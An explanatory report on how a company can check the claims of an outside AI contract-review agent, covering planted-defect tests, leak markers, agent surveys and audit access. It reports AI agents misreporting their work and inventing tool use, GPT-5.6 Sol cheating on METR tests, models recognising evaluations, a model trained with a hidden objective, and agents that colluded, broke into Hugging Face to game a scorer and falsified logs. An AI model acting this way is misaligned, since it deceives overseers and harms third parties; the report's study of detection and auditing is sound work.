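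Some agents read a defect and still missed it. When a model had only the defective proof to check, it sometimes restated the faulty step in its correct, textbook form and then approved it. A review agent could make the same mistake with a clause that differs from the standard wording by one word.

In a second experiment, Smyth and colleagues required six of the models to delegate part of the work to subagents. The share of defects reported rose from 49.9% to 69.6%. The share of incomplete reviews that were misleading also rose, from 80.7% to 93.8%. But fewer reviews were incomplete, so the total number of misleading ones fell from about 276 to 183 out of 600.

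These rates probably overstate the problem in ordinary use. The researchers designed the scenarios to be demanding, partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe misrepresentation of success in only about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions, though that is a narrower category than failing to mention a gap.

Agents' accounts of their tools can be wrong too. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) tested 13 mostly older models and found that they invented tool use in 0% to 42.5% of the runs with a wrong answer, depending on the model. Much of this came from the control loop. When a model requested a tool and gave a final answer in the same output, the loop accepted the answer and stopped before running the tool. The answer then contained the result the model had expected from the tool. One model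 called its tools in 61% of runs with this loop and in 93.5% with another. A bug in firm F's code might therefore lead the review agent to report a database search that never ran, even if model M is usually accurate.

*AgentDecept* (2026) describes a case relevant to claim 4. Gemini 3.1 Pro had to clean up an email account. It used up its allowed requests and deleted nothing, but reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. The review agent's message "contract deleted" could be wrong in the same way if it came from the model and not from the storage system.

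A client can include questions that the agent has no way to answer. According to *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), most tests of tool use give an invented result the same score as an honest report that the tool failed, when neither solves the task. The client could ask the review agent to summarise a court judgment that doesn't exist. The agent passes if it says it found nothing. If it supplies a summary, it might also invent results when its database is offline.

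### Probing for memory and hidden tools

The client can test claim 4, that firm F deletes the contract and shares it with nobody, by adding a marker to the contract. A marker is text that occurs nowhere else, so its reappearance would reveal a copy. *ContextLeak* (2025) used markers to look for leaks of private data from a model's input. One kind of marker was a string of 64 random hexadecimal digits. There are about 10⁷⁷ such strings, so a model could not produce the right one by chance.

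The marker has to survive the processing of the document. Some commercial products hide a link in a file to alert the owner when someone opens the file. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) points out that services which feed documents to language models typically strip out active content like these links, and that marks in the formatting disappear when software extracts the plain text. The marker should therefore be in the words of the contract. An invented subsidiary with an unusual name and a made-up head office would attract less attention than 64 random digits.

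After the review, the client could open a second account with firm F and ask where the subsidiary has its head office. If the agent gives the right town, firm F almost certainly kept the contract and let another customer's task use it. If only the original account gets the right answer, firm F kept the contract but may not have shared it. A client that sends the contract to several firms should name a different subsidiary in each copy, so that it can tell which firm leaked it.

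If the marker never reappears, the client has learned almost nothing. Suppose it thinks there is a 30% chance that firm F keeps contracts, and a 2% chance that the marker would reappear if the firm does. Not seeing the marker then lowers the client's estimate only from 30% to 29.6%. The contract could be on a backup tape that no agent reads, or in a training set for a model that firm F hasn't released yet.

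To check that the review agent can use its legal database, the client could ask about a judgment added to the database that morning and not published anywhere else. A correct answer is good evidence that the agent has access. A question about a famous case would not test this, because the model may have learned about the case in training.

To look for undisclosed tools, the client could ask for something that is very hard to produce without one, such as the SHA-256 hash of a random sentence. This is a kind of digital fingerprint that software computes easily but language models usually can't. A correct hash would suggest that the agent can run code, which would contradict claim 3, that the legal database is its only tool. But a refusal wouldn't support claim 3, because firm F might have told the agent to run code only when reviewing a contract.

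The client could also put a link to its own server in the contract and watch for visits. A visit would show that something at firm F can open web pages, though the visitor could be a security scanner that checks incoming files rather than the agent.

Asking the agent to list its tools is easier but less reliable. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) collected users' accounts of failures. It classified 3.1% of them as agents misdescribing their tools or capabilities, and 10.3% as agents misdescribing what they had done.

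### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

An agent can also reach the expected answer by cheating. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that it had tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in hours of work for a human expert, that METR predicts the model would complete half the time. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to the model's results on over a hundred software tasks.

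GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In some runs, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the contents of the secret tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

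The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated these runs:

| Runs with cheating count as | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. Dropping the runs left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR's tasks give reliable results.

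METR could make these distinctions because it had records of what the model did. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the usual process. The evaluators run each task six times, then use language models, keyword searches and manual inspection to flag suspicious runs. Several people review the flagged runs and decide how to score them. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR also had the model's raw reasoning.

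A client that saw only the submissions would have counted them as successes because they passed the tests. It would have arrived at the figure of over 270 hours, about 24 times the one from METR's usual method, with no sign in the scores that anything was wrong.

A client testing a review agent can make cheating harder. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, recommends removing anything from the test environment that reveals the solution, such as the edit history of a software project. For a planted clause, this means deleting the document's tracked changes, which would otherwise show what the client had inserted. CAISI also suggests scoring with extra checks that the agent doesn't know about. The client should also avoid published test contracts, because an agent with undisclosed web access could look up the answers.

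CAISI mainly recommends reading the transcripts of the test runs, and it warns that spot checks may miss rare cheating. A client could ask firm F for transcripts, but firm F would have to reveal some of what it keeps secret, and the client would have to trust that the transcripts were complete.

### Models that recognise a test

An agent that recognises it is being tested (evaluation awareness) could behave differently in tests than in real work. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that a model's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 2% of cases early in one experimental training run and in 20.6% later on.

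Newer results are harder to interpret. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5. The model might notice tests less often, or it might notice them without writing it down, a possibility OpenAI raises in its documentation for the model.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) gives some reason to take that possibility seriously. It examined six models with published weights and found that all of them distinguish internally between tests and ordinary use. It also cites an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model's responses described the situation as a test so often that the results would have been unreliable.

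A model may recognise a test without behaving differently. A client can't directly measure either the recognition or its effect, because it can't see the model's reasoning or weights. It could, however, plant clauses in 200 contracts that look like tests, with names such as "Sample Supplier Ltd", and in 200 that look like its normal business. If the agent found 95% of the clauses in the test-like contracts and 85% in the others, a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 trials. If it did equally well on both, the client could be a little more confident that its tests reflect the agent's normal behaviour, although the agent may have recognised both groups as tests.

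### Checking the result instead of the agent

Many of these difficulties matter less if the client can easily check each result. A company that orders a sorting function can run it on thousands of lists and see whether the output is in order. The company then has little reason to care which model wrote the function or whether the agent described its work honestly. If the review agent cites a court judgment, a lawyer can read the cited passage. Evaluation awareness doesn't affect these checks, because they examine the agent's real work.

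The check has to cover what the client wanted. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had put the finished code in the wrong place, so the request it was supposed to update remained unchanged. Of the inaccurate claims in that study, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved. An agent may also target the check itself, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it extracted information about hidden tests.

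Incorrect citations can also pass a superficial check. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examines papers in which AI research agents attribute numbers to the wrong thing. A program that only checks whether a number appears in the cited source would miss such an error, so someone has to read and understand the passage. If a table cites sixty passages, this could take as long as writing the table.

In the contract review, missed clauses are still the part that takes the most work to check. The client could estimate how many there are by sending the contract to a second agent. Suppose the first agent finds 18 unfavourable clauses, the second finds 16, and 12 are on both lists. The second agent found 12 of the first agent's 18, or two thirds. If it is equally good at finding the rest, its 16 clauses are two thirds of the total, which would be 24. The two lists together contain 22 clauses, so both agents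 would have missed about two.

This assumes that the agents make independent mistakes. If both use model M, they will probably overlook the same clauses, and the estimate will be too low. The method also gives a second operator a copy of the confidential contract, and checking the table doesn't show whether either operator has deleted its copy.

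## What surveys and cases of deployed agents show

Before testing a particular review agent, a company might want to know how many agents already work through A2A, how much their operators disclose, and how often their claims are false. Surveys give rough answers to the first two questions, but there are only individual cases for the third.

### How many companies use A2A

The Linux Foundation (2026) announced more than 150 supporting organisations in April 2026, and Rijo's figure of 5 in 22 AI firms dates from November. Both could be right, because the two figures measure different things.

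Some supporters build A2A into products for other companies, as Microsoft and Amazon have done with their platforms for making agents. They count as supporters even if few of their customers turn the feature on. The announcement also mentions live deployments in supply chains, financial services, insurance and IT operations, but gives no number. Rijo's figure depends heavily on which firms were counted, because the group is small. Including five more firms that all used A2A would have raised the share from 23% to 37%.

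*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides a third, more clearly defined count. It draws on the public documentation of 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025. Twenty supported MCP and six supported A2A. All six were platforms on which businesses build and run agents.

None of these figures measures how many tasks agents send to agents at other companies, and the number may still be small. TechTarget's *All agentic AI data access, orchestration hinges on these two standards* describes a consultancy, Emerton Data, that uses MCP heavily but A2A much less so far. A partner at the firm says companies are still building agents that each do a single job. Agents in general are far more common. In a mid-2025 McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies, cited by Staufer and colleagues, 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with them.

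### What lies behind a published Agent Card

The 310 valid Agent Cards that Guirao Aguilera and colleagues used to test their screening system also give an idea of how many agents are open to strangers. The researchers collected the cards by probing domains from the March 2026 index of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and about one domain in 116,000 had a valid card.

This is a lower limit on the number of A2A agents. The search couldn't find cards that operators keep in private registries or give directly to their clients. It probably also excluded many older cards, because it counted only cards with all eight fields that version 1.0 requires. Version 0.3 used different fields in place of one of these, the list of supported interfaces. At least one company with A2A agents in production was still using version 0.3 in August 2026.

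A valid card may also lead to little or no working service. In *OpenSea Ships An A2A Card That Points At Real Work*, Kin Lane (2026), who writes about software interfaces, reports that most of the companies he looked at publish a generic card with one skill, served by the platform that hosts their documentation. OpenSea, a marketplace for digital collectibles, was an exception. Lane chose the companies himself, so "most" isn't an estimate for all published cards, but a client probably can't count on finding a working service at every valid address.

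Guirao Aguilera and colleagues don't report how many of the 310 cards were signed or how many of the agents required a login, although they could have counted both from the files they collected. Their "benign" label describes only a card's wording, so an abandoned agent's card could receive it as easily as a working agent's.

A follow-up study could verify every signature and send each agent a sample request from its own card. It would reveal little about agents that require a login, which are probably the ones businesses use for confidential work.

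### How much operators disclose

The AI Agent Index is the most detailed survey of what operators publish about their agents. Staufer and colleagues started with 95 candidates and kept 30 that could act with little supervision, were open to the public, and had either a large audience or an important developer. Twelve were chat products, 13 business platforms, and 5 agents that mainly operated a browser or a device. For each agent, the researchers looked for 45 pieces of information in documentation, websites, papers and demonstrations.

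| What the public documents contained | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A general safety framework from the developer | 15 |
| Detailed records of the agent's actions, with its reasoning | 10 |
| Results on tests of capability | 9 |
| Source code for the agent's framework | 7 |
| Results of the developer's own safety tests | 5 |
| A safety report on the agent itself, not just its model | 4 |
| Documented testing by an outside party | 3 |

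The three agents with documented outside testing were Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex. For another 23, the researchers found no information about outside testing. The remaining four seem to fall in between. HubSpot's Breeze may be one of them, since HubSpot names the company that tried to break into its system but publishes neither the method nor the results. The figure of four safety reports is slightly uncertain, because the number is only two in one of the paper's case studies.

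A model's documentation can't fill this gap. Staufer and colleagues warn that buyers who rely on it may get false assurance about the agent.

Eight of the 45 items concerned safety, giving 240 safety entries across the 30 agents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of them. The business platforms had the largest share missing, at 66%, compared with 44% for the chat products. All six agents that supported A2A were business platforms, so the agents a client is most likely to meet over the protocol come from the least documented group, though these six might be better documented than the rest of that group.

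Business platforms tend to publish different evidence. They treat safety mainly as data protection, and many list certifications such as SOC 2, an outside examination of a company's controls over data. Only 5 of the 30 agents had no compliance standard documented. Claim 4 is that firm F deletes the contract and shares it with nobody. An examination of data controls that covered deletion would be more relevant to this claim than a test of whether the model refuses dangerous requests.

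Some operators also know less about their own agents than a client might assume. HubSpot, for example, supplies the software for its Breeze platform, and a business customer configures the agent. Staufer and colleagues point out that the customer can't inspect the model's behaviour and the platform provider can't foresee every use. If firm F built its review agent this way, it might answer a client's questions honestly and still be unable to say which model had processed the contract.

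The researchers didn't test any of the agents, so an entry in the Index shows that information exists but doesn't confirm that it is accurate. A blank entry means they found nothing public, though the developer may have run tests without publishing them. They gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only 4 of the 30 sent substantive comments. The Index excludes specialised products such as legal analysis agents, so firm F's agent wouldn't have qualified. Smaller operators may disclose less than the companies in the Index, or they may disclose more to win over clients who have never heard of them.

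### How Eon's agents work together

The Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* (Rachel Neriya Schifter, August 2026) describes in detail how Eon, which sells a cloud data platform, uses A2A. Eon's assistant, Buzz, answers questions about a company's cloud systems, customer records, support requests and call transcripts. A root agent reads each question, chooses a specialist agent and assembles the reply. About twenty specialists run inside the same service as the root agent, so the root agent can reach them with ordinary function calls.

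Three kinds of specialist agent had to run elsewhere. The triage agent holds credentials for Eon's production systems that Buzz shouldn't have, and Eon updates it along with those systems. The "Eon agent" manages data definitions, such as what counts as an active customer, and changes whenever the data model does. The third kind is an agent that a customer has built for itself, whose source code Eon will never see.

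Eon could have written a custom connection for each of the first two kinds of agent, but not for agents that customers hadn't built yet, so it needed a common standard. Only the customers' agents are opaque to Eon. For the other two kinds, A2A mainly lets teams within one company release software separately.

A customer's administrator adds an agent by entering its address and login details. Buzz fetches the Agent Card and turns the listed skills and sample requests into a tool description, which the root agent's model uses to route questions. One of the sample requests on the Eon agent's card is "Show failures by account this month", so the model is likely to send similar questions to that agent.

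The agent's own operator therefore writes the text that determines whether the agent gets work. If a customer's agent had the same sample on its card, it would compete for the same questions even if its answers were worse. Eon added a setting that lets users call an agent by name but stops Buzz from choosing it automatically. Eon also checks every address it receives, so that nobody can use one to make Buzz send requests to internal systems. Neither measure tests whether an agent has the skills on its card, but the purchasing company could use the first to require that a person choose the reviewer for any confidential contract.

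Eon chooses between MCP and A2A based on who determines what an answer means. An MCP server returns rows of data, and the caller interprets them. When Buzz asks the Eon agent a question, that agent decides which tables to combine and how to define the quantity. The definitions can vary by team and region, so the agent also needs to know who is asking. Eon passes the user's identity in the conversation identifier. This workaround depends on Eon owning both ends.

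This makes an answer hard for a second person to check. Suppose an employee copies Schifter's example, "Tasks succeeded 41,203 times last week", into a report. A colleague who doubts the number would want to know which tasks it includes, which days make up the week and what counts as success, but the sentence doesn't include any of this. Asking Buzz again might not help, because Buzz could use a different definition for the colleague's role and give a different, equally correct number.

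Eon considered this problem the biggest gap it had found in the A2A protocol, and wrote an extension to address it. The remote agent now returns a structured envelope, DataContext, alongside the text. The envelope is meant to preserve the answer's provenance as the answer passes from one agent to another.

A colleague who has the provenance and access to the data can repeat the calculation, which is a much better check than asking the agent whether it is sure. But the envelope comes from the same agent as the answer. Eon can check its own agents' envelopes against their internal records, but an envelope from a customer's agent is another claim that Eon has to trust or verify.

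If firm F adopted something similar, its envelope might list the court judgments the review agent had consulted and the pages it had processed. The purchasing company could look up the judgments but would have no independent way to confirm that the agent had processed the pages.

The extension also works only between agents that know about it. A2A identifies each extension by a URI, a name in the form of a web address, but Schifter notes that there is nowhere to look up what a given URI means. A client from another company would need custom code to read Eon's envelope. Schifter would like a public registry to solve this.

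Eon would choose A2A again, mainly because customers can add agents without Eon releasing new code. Schifter also reports that the protocol introduced new kinds of failure, three of which reached users early on. This is one company's account, published by the foundation that hosts A2A, so it may not be typical, but it is more credible than the usual success story because it openly describes problems.

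### When the inside differs from the claim

Nate was a shopping app that offered to complete purchases at other companies' online shops. In April 2025, federal prosecutors in New York charged its founder and former chief executive with securities fraud and wire fraud. They allege that he raised more than $40 million from investors by claiming that artificial intelligence completed the purchases, when workers in the Philippines and elsewhere were doing them by hand. They put the true rate of automation at effectively zero. The US Securities and Exchange Commission filed a parallel civil complaint. Both filings contain allegations, not court findings.

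The app's output would not have exposed such a gap, because a shopper who ordered shoes received them whether software or a person had filled in the order form. The alleged victims were investors, who can usually ask a company for more information than its customers can. The public first learned of the manual work in 2022, when the technology news site The Information reported on it, almost three years before the charges.

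A similar gap at firm F could matter even if the table of clauses were excellent. If people did some of the reviewing, they would read the confidential contract, which the purchasing company might never have agreed to. Checking the table for errors wouldn't reveal their involvement, since a good human reviewer would also produce a good table.

Outsiders with the right data can sometimes find a discrepancy. Perplexity, an AI search company, publishes the names that its web crawlers use to identify themselves. Staufer and colleagues cite a 2025 investigation by Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites. Cloudflare reported that Perplexity also used undeclared crawlers with generic names to get around websites' blocks. Perplexity disputed this. Cloudflare could investigate because the requests reached servers whose traffic it could see. The purchasing company cannot see the requests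 that firm F sends to other companies.

These cases can't be used to calculate a rate of false claims, because nobody has a good estimate of the chance that a false claim is discovered. Ten known cases could come from 20 false claims with a 50% chance of discovery, or from 1,000 with a 1% chance. The audits of model endpoints come closer to a rate because the researchers chose a set of services and tested all of them, but they could do this only for a claim that leaves traces in the output.

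More disclosure wouldn't necessarily expose more false claims. A survey based on public documents, like the AI Agent Index, would have counted Nate's description of its automation as disclosure. An operator that published a false deletion policy would appear more transparent in such a survey than one that published nothing.

The known cases are also likely to be the easiest to discover. Employees may talk to journalists, investors may lose money and demand an investigation, or a network company may notice strange traffic. If firm F carelessly left the purchasing company's contract on a backup tape, there would be no angry investors or strange traffic, and perhaps no employee would know.

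## What auditors with inside access can find

An auditor could find the purchasing company's contract on a backup tape if firm F had left it there and let the auditor look at its tapes. An audit can establish only what the operator's disclosures allow, so a client who receives an audit report should find out what access the auditor had.

### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With black-box access, the auditor can send inputs and study the outputs, as any client can. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens. White-box access lets the auditor read the model's weights, observe its internal activity and retrain it. Outside-the-box access gives the auditor information about how the developer built and deployed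 the system, including training data, documentation and internal test results.

They put source code in the last group. But an agent's control loop and system prompt are part of the agent itself, so they fit better under white-box access.

An auditor at firm F would need different material for each of the five claims:

| Claim | What the auditor could examine | What the auditor could still miss |
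|---|---|---|
| 1. Firm F runs the agent | Cloud accounts, supplier contracts, staff | A subcontractor nobody mentions |
| 2. It uses model M | The weights, or the code and bills for a rented model | A substitution by the company that rents out M |
| 3. Its only tool is a legal database | The tool list in the code, records of outgoing traffic | A second copy of the agent running different code |
| 4. It deletes the contract and shares it with nobody | Disks, backups, deletion settings, traffic records | Copies in places firm F did not show |
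| 5. It finds at least 95% of unfavourable clauses | Results on marked contracts, with the agent's logs | Poor results on contracts unlike the test set |

Auditors checking claims 1 and 4 mostly need access to documents, storage and people, so white-box access to the model hardly helps. Code is especially useful for claim 3 because it shows which tools the loop can offer the model in any run.

For claim 4, the client could tell the auditor the name of the invented subsidiary it had put in its contract as a marker, and the auditor could search firm F's disks and backups for that name after the promised deletion date. Finding the name would refute the claim. If the search found nothing, that would show only that the contract was probably not in the places searched, but the client could learn much less from outside.

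### How far black-box testing goes

Casper and colleagues argued that auditors at the time mostly had too little access. Black-box auditors tend to miss rare failures and backdoors, and they can't study the parts of a system separately. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault. If the review agent left out a penalty clause, an auditor with the logs could see whether the page containing it reached the model.

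Companies have reason to refuse deeper access because an auditor might leak the weights or code. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any analysis on a model without being able to copy it, having them work in secure rooms, and binding them by contract. Firm F could use the same arrangements to protect its prompts.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should have at least black-box access, because querying an AI system repeatedly is simple, works whatever is inside the system, and shows how the system actually behaves. The last advantage matters for agents, since an auditor who examined M's weights but never ran firm F's agent would learn nothing about the system prompt or the file conversion. But the paper's statement that the results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to the system's behaviour in practice is too strong, because an operator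 or a model may treat a test differently from real work.

The two positions are compatible, since Casper and colleagues want auditors to have more than black-box access and do not suggest giving up behavioural tests. The practical dispute is over whether auditors would find enough with the extra access to justify the burden on the operator.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly. Reward models are automatic graders used in training, and they make errors that a language model can exploit. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents describing such errors, then rewarded it for exploiting some of them, for example by adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. The model then exploited other errors from the documents that it had never been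 rewarded for exploiting, which suggests it had learned a general objective. The researchers also trained it not to reveal this objective.

Four teams who knew none of this then investigated the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included searching the training data, trying to provoke revealing behaviour, and using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the objective.

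This is good evidence that inside access can help, but one team's failure doesn't show that black-box auditors would usually fail. That team lacked both the weights and the data, so we can't tell which of the two it needed. The data may have mattered a lot, because it included documents that explicitly described the errors. If Firm F rented M, it couldn't give an auditor the training data, because only M's maker would have it. In a follow-up, the researchers found that the model could reveal its objective when it had to write the user's side of a conversation. This test requires some control over the input format but not the weights.

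More recent arguments for access concern timing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outside evaluators have often received only the finished model, shortly before release, although some of the most serious risks arise earlier, while the company is still using the model internally. Apollo performs this kind of evaluation and three of its staff were among Casper's co-authors, so it has an interest in the conclusion. However, an incident in July 2026 supports its point.

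### The Hugging Face intrusion from outside and inside

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but didn't know which model was behind them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Five days later, OpenAI announced that the models were its own, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face couldn't tell from its detailed server records who ran the agent or what model it used, which are the subjects of claims 1 and 2.

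The models' motive looked fairly simple from outside. They were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, and Fortune (2026) wrote that they were looking for the answers in Hugging Face's datasets.

OpenAI had records that Hugging Face lacked. OpenAI's technical report on the incident traces related activity by its agents back to May. But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the breach. An operator can evidently have the relevant records and not understand them in time, so firm F could answer honestly about its own agent and still be wrong.

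OpenAI then let in three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

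The agents' written reasoning pointed to a different motive. Many of them had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed, and they wanted to trick the program that would score them. They had already worked out how to produce the expected answers, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained improperly. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer didn't check how answers were obtained. Someone who saw only Hugging Face's servers could hardly have guessed this motive, because it rested on a mistaken belief about a program inside OpenAI.

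The investigators had to ask OpenAI for data because they couldn't fetch it themselves. At first, OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On their last visit they received 1,196, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. To check whether anything important was missing, they drew 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

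An auditor at firm F could similarly compare the review agent's logs with the legal database's own record of searches. If the database's record included searches that were missing from the logs, the logs would be incomplete.

Logs can also contain false entries. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, agents falsified the record of some of their actions. All the cases the investigators found were small experiments, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. The agents seemed uninterested in falsifying their written reasoning, apparently because they didn't expect the scorer to read it, so it is somewhat better evidence of their motives.

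The amount of material was a bigger problem. Three people couldn't read over a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they delegated much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. These agents made errors that the investigators sometimes didn't notice for a while, and the investigators couldn't rule out that some had lied. The counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than the account of motives, which depends more on the analysis agents' summaries.

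OpenAI had also deactivated the main model, so the investigators couldn't test it. The agreed questions left out how the behaviour arose in training and how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some judgement calls in the drafting, but they stand by their findings.

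### Evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. On 18 September, more than 100 researchers and others signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), on what would make such evaluations credible. Under the letter's conditions, evaluators should keep full editorial control and disclose what access they had. They should not be owned by an AI company, have other significant business with it, or accept payment that depends on what they find.

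Publication was the difficult part of the negotiations. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, both companies were still seeking strict control on 5 October over what evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. By late November, the companies had agreed to several arrangements, whose terms appear in Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and in long quotations in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

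| Evaluator | Company | Task | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risk assessment | Six staff with internal access, and no company veto over findings |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Review of one chapter of a risk report | Narrow scope, and publication needs approval |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer | Six staff for four months, and OpenAI may redact confidential evidence |
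| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Analysis of model internals during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's arrangement with Anthropic seems closest to the September pledge. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly dispute them without revealing the withheld information.

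OpenAI's arrangements are more restrictive. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of an AI safety research group, as saying that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Mowshowitz considers the evaluators credible and their work valuable but concludes, rightly it seems, that the terms don't meet the pledge.

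OpenAI and Anthropic each choose their own evaluators, which raises concerns about independence. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve individual members of the evaluators' teams. Anthropic's first named evaluator was Faculty, part of the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for this work and already runs a joint business group with it, which conflicts with the open letter's condition about other commercial business. Firm F's auditor would have a similar problem if it depended on firm F for future work.

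Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify each of a developer's specific safety claims. Apollo is testing four such claims at OpenAI, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developer's intentions. This method would suit the contract review, where an auditor could test each of firm F's five claims and report on them separately, including any it could not assess.

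But these evaluations wouldn't tell the purchasing company much about the review agent. They concern dangerous behaviour by the most capable models and don't cover firm F's storage or prompts, even if firm F uses one of those models. METR can't see customer data under its agreement with Anthropic, so even at Anthropic it couldn't check a promise like claim 4 by looking through stored customer files.

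Legislation so far has a similar focus. Illinois SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028, but only for large AI developers. If firm F is a small company that rents M, the audits might cover M's maker, but F would need an audit only if its clients insisted on one.

### What an audit report tells an absent client

Suppose that firm F does hire an auditor. The purchasing agent wasn't present at the audit, so the auditor has to record the results in a form that the client can check later:

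1. Firm F gives the auditor the agent's system prompt, code, tool list and deletion settings, and identifies the version of M it uses.
2. The auditor computes a hash of each file. Even a small change to a file would produce a different hash.
3. The auditor examines the agent and writes a report that lists the hashes, the claims it assessed, the access it had, the methods it used, the dates and whatever it couldn't check.
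4. The auditor signs the report with its private key.

Once the purchasing agent has checked the signature with a key it got from the auditor, it knows that the auditor made these statements about a particular version of the audited agent on particular dates. As Casper and colleagues argue, nobody can properly interpret an audit's results without the details about access and methods. "Passed an independent audit" could mean that the auditor spent an afternoon asking test questions or a month examining the firm's disks.

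Suppose the auditor finds a recall of 96% and signs the report on 3 March. The next day, after complaints that the tables are too long, firm F adds a sentence to the system prompt: "List only the ten most serious clauses." If the agent follows it, its recall on a contract with twenty unfavourable clauses will be at most 50%.

The report's signature is still valid, and everything in it is still true of the 3 March version. The new prompt has a different hash, but the client can't compute that hash because it never receives the prompt. Firm F could publish the current hash on its Agent Card, but if it forgot to update the card, or chose not to, the client would see the old hash and conclude that nothing had changed.

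After this change, the finding on claim 5 no longer applies. The findings on claims 1 to 3 should still hold, because the new sentence doesn't affect who runs the agent, which model it uses or which tools the loop offers. The finding on deletion should also hold, since deletion depends on the storage settings. A different edit could affect other claims. For example, if the new prompt told the agent to quote whole clauses when it searched the legal database, more of the contract would leave firm F. An audit report is therefore more useful if it specifies which components each finding depends on.

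The client's own tests might not detect the shorter tables. If it planted one unfavourable clause in each of 200 otherwise clean contracts, the agent would never reach the limit of ten, and its score would stay the same. An auditor who read the new prompt would see the limit at once and could test its effect with one contract containing twenty unfavourable clauses.

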